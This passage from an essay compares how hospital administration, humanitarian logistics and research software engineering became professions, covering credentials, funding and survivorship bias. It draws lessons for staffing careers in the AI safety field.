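*An RSE Group Model* (2022) explains that Princeton couldn't find enough people who had already worked as research software engineers, because few such posts existed, so most people hired had never held one. Many had probably done similar work under another title. Research software engineers often come from an academic discipline and usually have no formal training in software engineering, according to *Challenges in designing research infrastructure software in multi-stakeholder contexts* (2025). Universities therefore met part of the demand by offering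 careers to researchers who liked writing software.

Hettrick, who helped lead the campaign, predicted in 2016 that within a few years, hiring a research software engineer would be as common as hiring a postdoctoral researcher. Progress was slower. By 2021 almost 30 of Britain's 165 higher education institutions had a team, according to *The Rise of a New Digital Third Space Professional in Higher Education* (2021). *Research Software Engineering in 2030* (2023) put the number at 40 or more, so about three-quarters still had none.

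The campaign also created a new shortage of managers. Its founders hadn't expected to need teams, or people to run them. More than ten years of publicity, public money and new teams established research software engineering as a career but didn't end the shortage of staff. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Research Software Engineers* now describes strong competition for staff, especially team leaders, and says engineers are still scarce partly because there is no clear training route. Operations and senior technical posts only began to emerge as separate jobs in 2023–2025, according to *A (Brief) History of Research Software Engineering* (Turner, 2025).

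Researchers probably get better software from these engineers. *Ten simple rules for PIs to integrate Research Software Engineering* (2025) argues that good engineering improves software and that better software leads to better research. This is plausible, but the guide is meant to persuade research leaders, and its argument is weaker evidence than a comparison of projects with and without an engineer would be. Demand is somewhat better evidence. Hettrick reported that researchers wanted far more of his team's time than it could provide, and people who had worked with an engineer before could judge whether the help was worth paying for.

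### How the three compare

| | Hospital administration | Humanitarian logistics | Research software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More complex hospitals run by people without management training | Poor recognition and training, then the 2004 tsunami | Software developers with no title or career in universities |
| Who acted | Superintendents, Michael Davis and universities | Logisticians and the Fritz Institute | A small group of developers and the Software Sustainability Institute |
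| Who paid | Kellogg for training, and government for hospital growth | The Fritz Institute, with some help from USAID | A public research funder and universities |
| Time to a working career path | About 30 years from the first degree programme, 65 from the first association | A certificate within a few years, but no clear date for a career path | Three years to the first fellowships, about ten to teams at 40 universities |
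| Evidence of better performance | Alumni reached senior posts | Logisticians believed training helped | Researchers asked for more help than teams could give |

These durations are approximate because the starting dates are partly a matter of choice. The research software profession seems to have formed quickly if we count from 2012, when the group chose a name, but universities had already employed people to do this work for decades.

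In all three cases, someone other than the employers and workers helped organise or pay for the change. But practitioners had begun organising before most of the outside money arrived. Hospital superintendents had an association decades before the first degree, and aid logisticians asked for a certificate before the tsunami drew wide attention to their problem. Donors mostly sped up work that practitioners had started, which supports the optimists' case. AI safety's operations staff could also start an association without waiting for a grant.

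Lasting careers seem to have depended more on funding for jobs than on certificates. Hospitals could pay administrators from patient revenue, and university teams could split an engineer's salary across many research projects. Aid agencies, by contrast, depended on donors who preferred to buy food and tents. Three cases can't prove this, but they suggest that an AI safety donor who funds a new qualification should also ask who will pay the people who earn it.

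None of these occupations needed to complete Wilensky's sequence to become useful. Research software engineers, for instance, aren't licensed and can't stop anyone else from writing code. AI safety needs enough good managers, but their profession doesn't need to be as exclusive as medicine.

Even the fastest of the three fields built its support profession slowly by AI safety's standards. A field that kept growing by 50% a year would be about 58 times as large after ten years. AI safety can't keep up that rate for long, but it would still have to build its careers while the jobs were changing.

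### What credentials cost

A credential helps an employer judge a stranger, but requiring one can exclude people who could do the job, which can worsen a shortage if every employer does it. In an invented example, 500 people apply for management jobs in a field, and 100 of them would do well. Thirty of the 500 have completed a new residency, and 15 of those 30 would do well. An employer who considers only former residents raises the share of good candidates from 20% to 50%. But if 40 employers with one post each adopt this rule, they have only 15 good candidates between them and have ruled out the other 85.

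The hospital model would have been hard for an experienced nurse to follow. She would have had to give up her job for a year of courses and then spend another year in training, perhaps being taught many things she already knew.

Professionalisation can also change who seems suitable for the work. Arndt and Bigelow found that early writing on hospital administration presented men as the right people for a job that women dominated. Men later took over much of the occupation, which is rare for work associated with women. Only 16 of the 102 founding fellows of the professional college were women.

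Credentials probably weren't the main cause. The writing that Arndt and Bigelow studied came before the first degree programme, and Becker Medical Library says that about half of the college's members in the 1940s were women. But the degree didn't remove the barriers. In the mid-1970s, a woman on Tulane University's hospital administration programme started a group so that female students could meet women who had succeeded in the field. Everett Fox, a graduate of the Chicago programme, founded a separate association to bring more African Americans into healthcare management.

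Another drawback is that training can become less relevant to the job. Kellogg's doctorates supplied teachers for hospital administration, but someone who goes straight from a master's degree to a doctorate may know more about studying hospitals than about running them. In 1990 Chicago moved its centre for health administration from the business school to what is now its school of social work, and the successor programme puts more emphasis on social service and public policy. The change may help future health officials but leave future hospital finance directors less prepared.

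Certificates can also drift by testing what is easy to mark. Students on the self-guided logistics course need 80% to pass each unit and can retake the tasks as often as they like. This is a sensible way to teach basic facts, but it doesn't show how someone would cope with a closed port and 200 lorries waiting outside. Candidates for the CILT(UK) certification also apply what they have learned in practice, with a coach who has worked in emergencies. Coaching is better suited to teaching the judgement that Wilensky thought people learn through supervision, but it costs more and takes up the time of experts who are already scarce.

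Research software engineering mostly avoided these problems by not requiring a credential. An employer can hire a physicist who taught themselves to write good code. But employers can't tell much about what someone can do from their job title, so they must look at the person's software. This is fairly easy because code, unlike a chief of staff's decisions, is often public.

### Occupations that did not become professions

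People write histories of professions that succeeded, so these three cases may make success look easier than it is. They also make donors look more important. If, for example, foundations tried to build 50 professions and three succeeded, while 12 of 200 other occupations succeeded without such help, the success rate would be 6% in both groups. Someone who read only about the three funded successes would still see a donor in every story and might conclude that donors were essential.

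Wilensky's study included newer and marginal occupations, which reduces this problem. Abbott's approach helps too, since anyone who studies a contest over a task has to consider the losers. Neither solves it completely, because an occupation has to be fairly prominent before a sociologist notices it.

People who train employees inside companies tried to become a profession, but the attempt stalled. *Is Training A Profession*, an article from April 1960, tested their work against eight criteria, including specialised knowledge, long preparation and a strong professional organisation. *Professionalism in Training and Development* warned that a group doesn't become professional just by calling itself so. Workplace trainers now have an association and voluntary certificates, but companies can still give the job to anyone. A plausible explanation, based on Wilensky's theory, is that most managers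 think they already know how to teach their own staff.

This failure was mild, because companies still employ trainers and many trainers have good careers. An occupation can therefore fill its posts even if it stalls as a profession. Wilensky's experience suggests that such cases are common. He was astonished by how many leaders of professional associations read his article and asked him how to gain professional status, and he refused to advise them.

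Comparisons within a successful occupation can also reduce the bias. Most British universities still had no research software team in 2023, and only seven of the 211 people who applied for the 2015 fellowships got one. A researcher could compare the winners' universities with those of the applicants who came closest to winning. If the winners' universities built lasting teams much sooner, the money probably made the difference. If the other universities built teams almost as fast, the fellowships mostly paid for teams that demand from researchers would have produced anyway.
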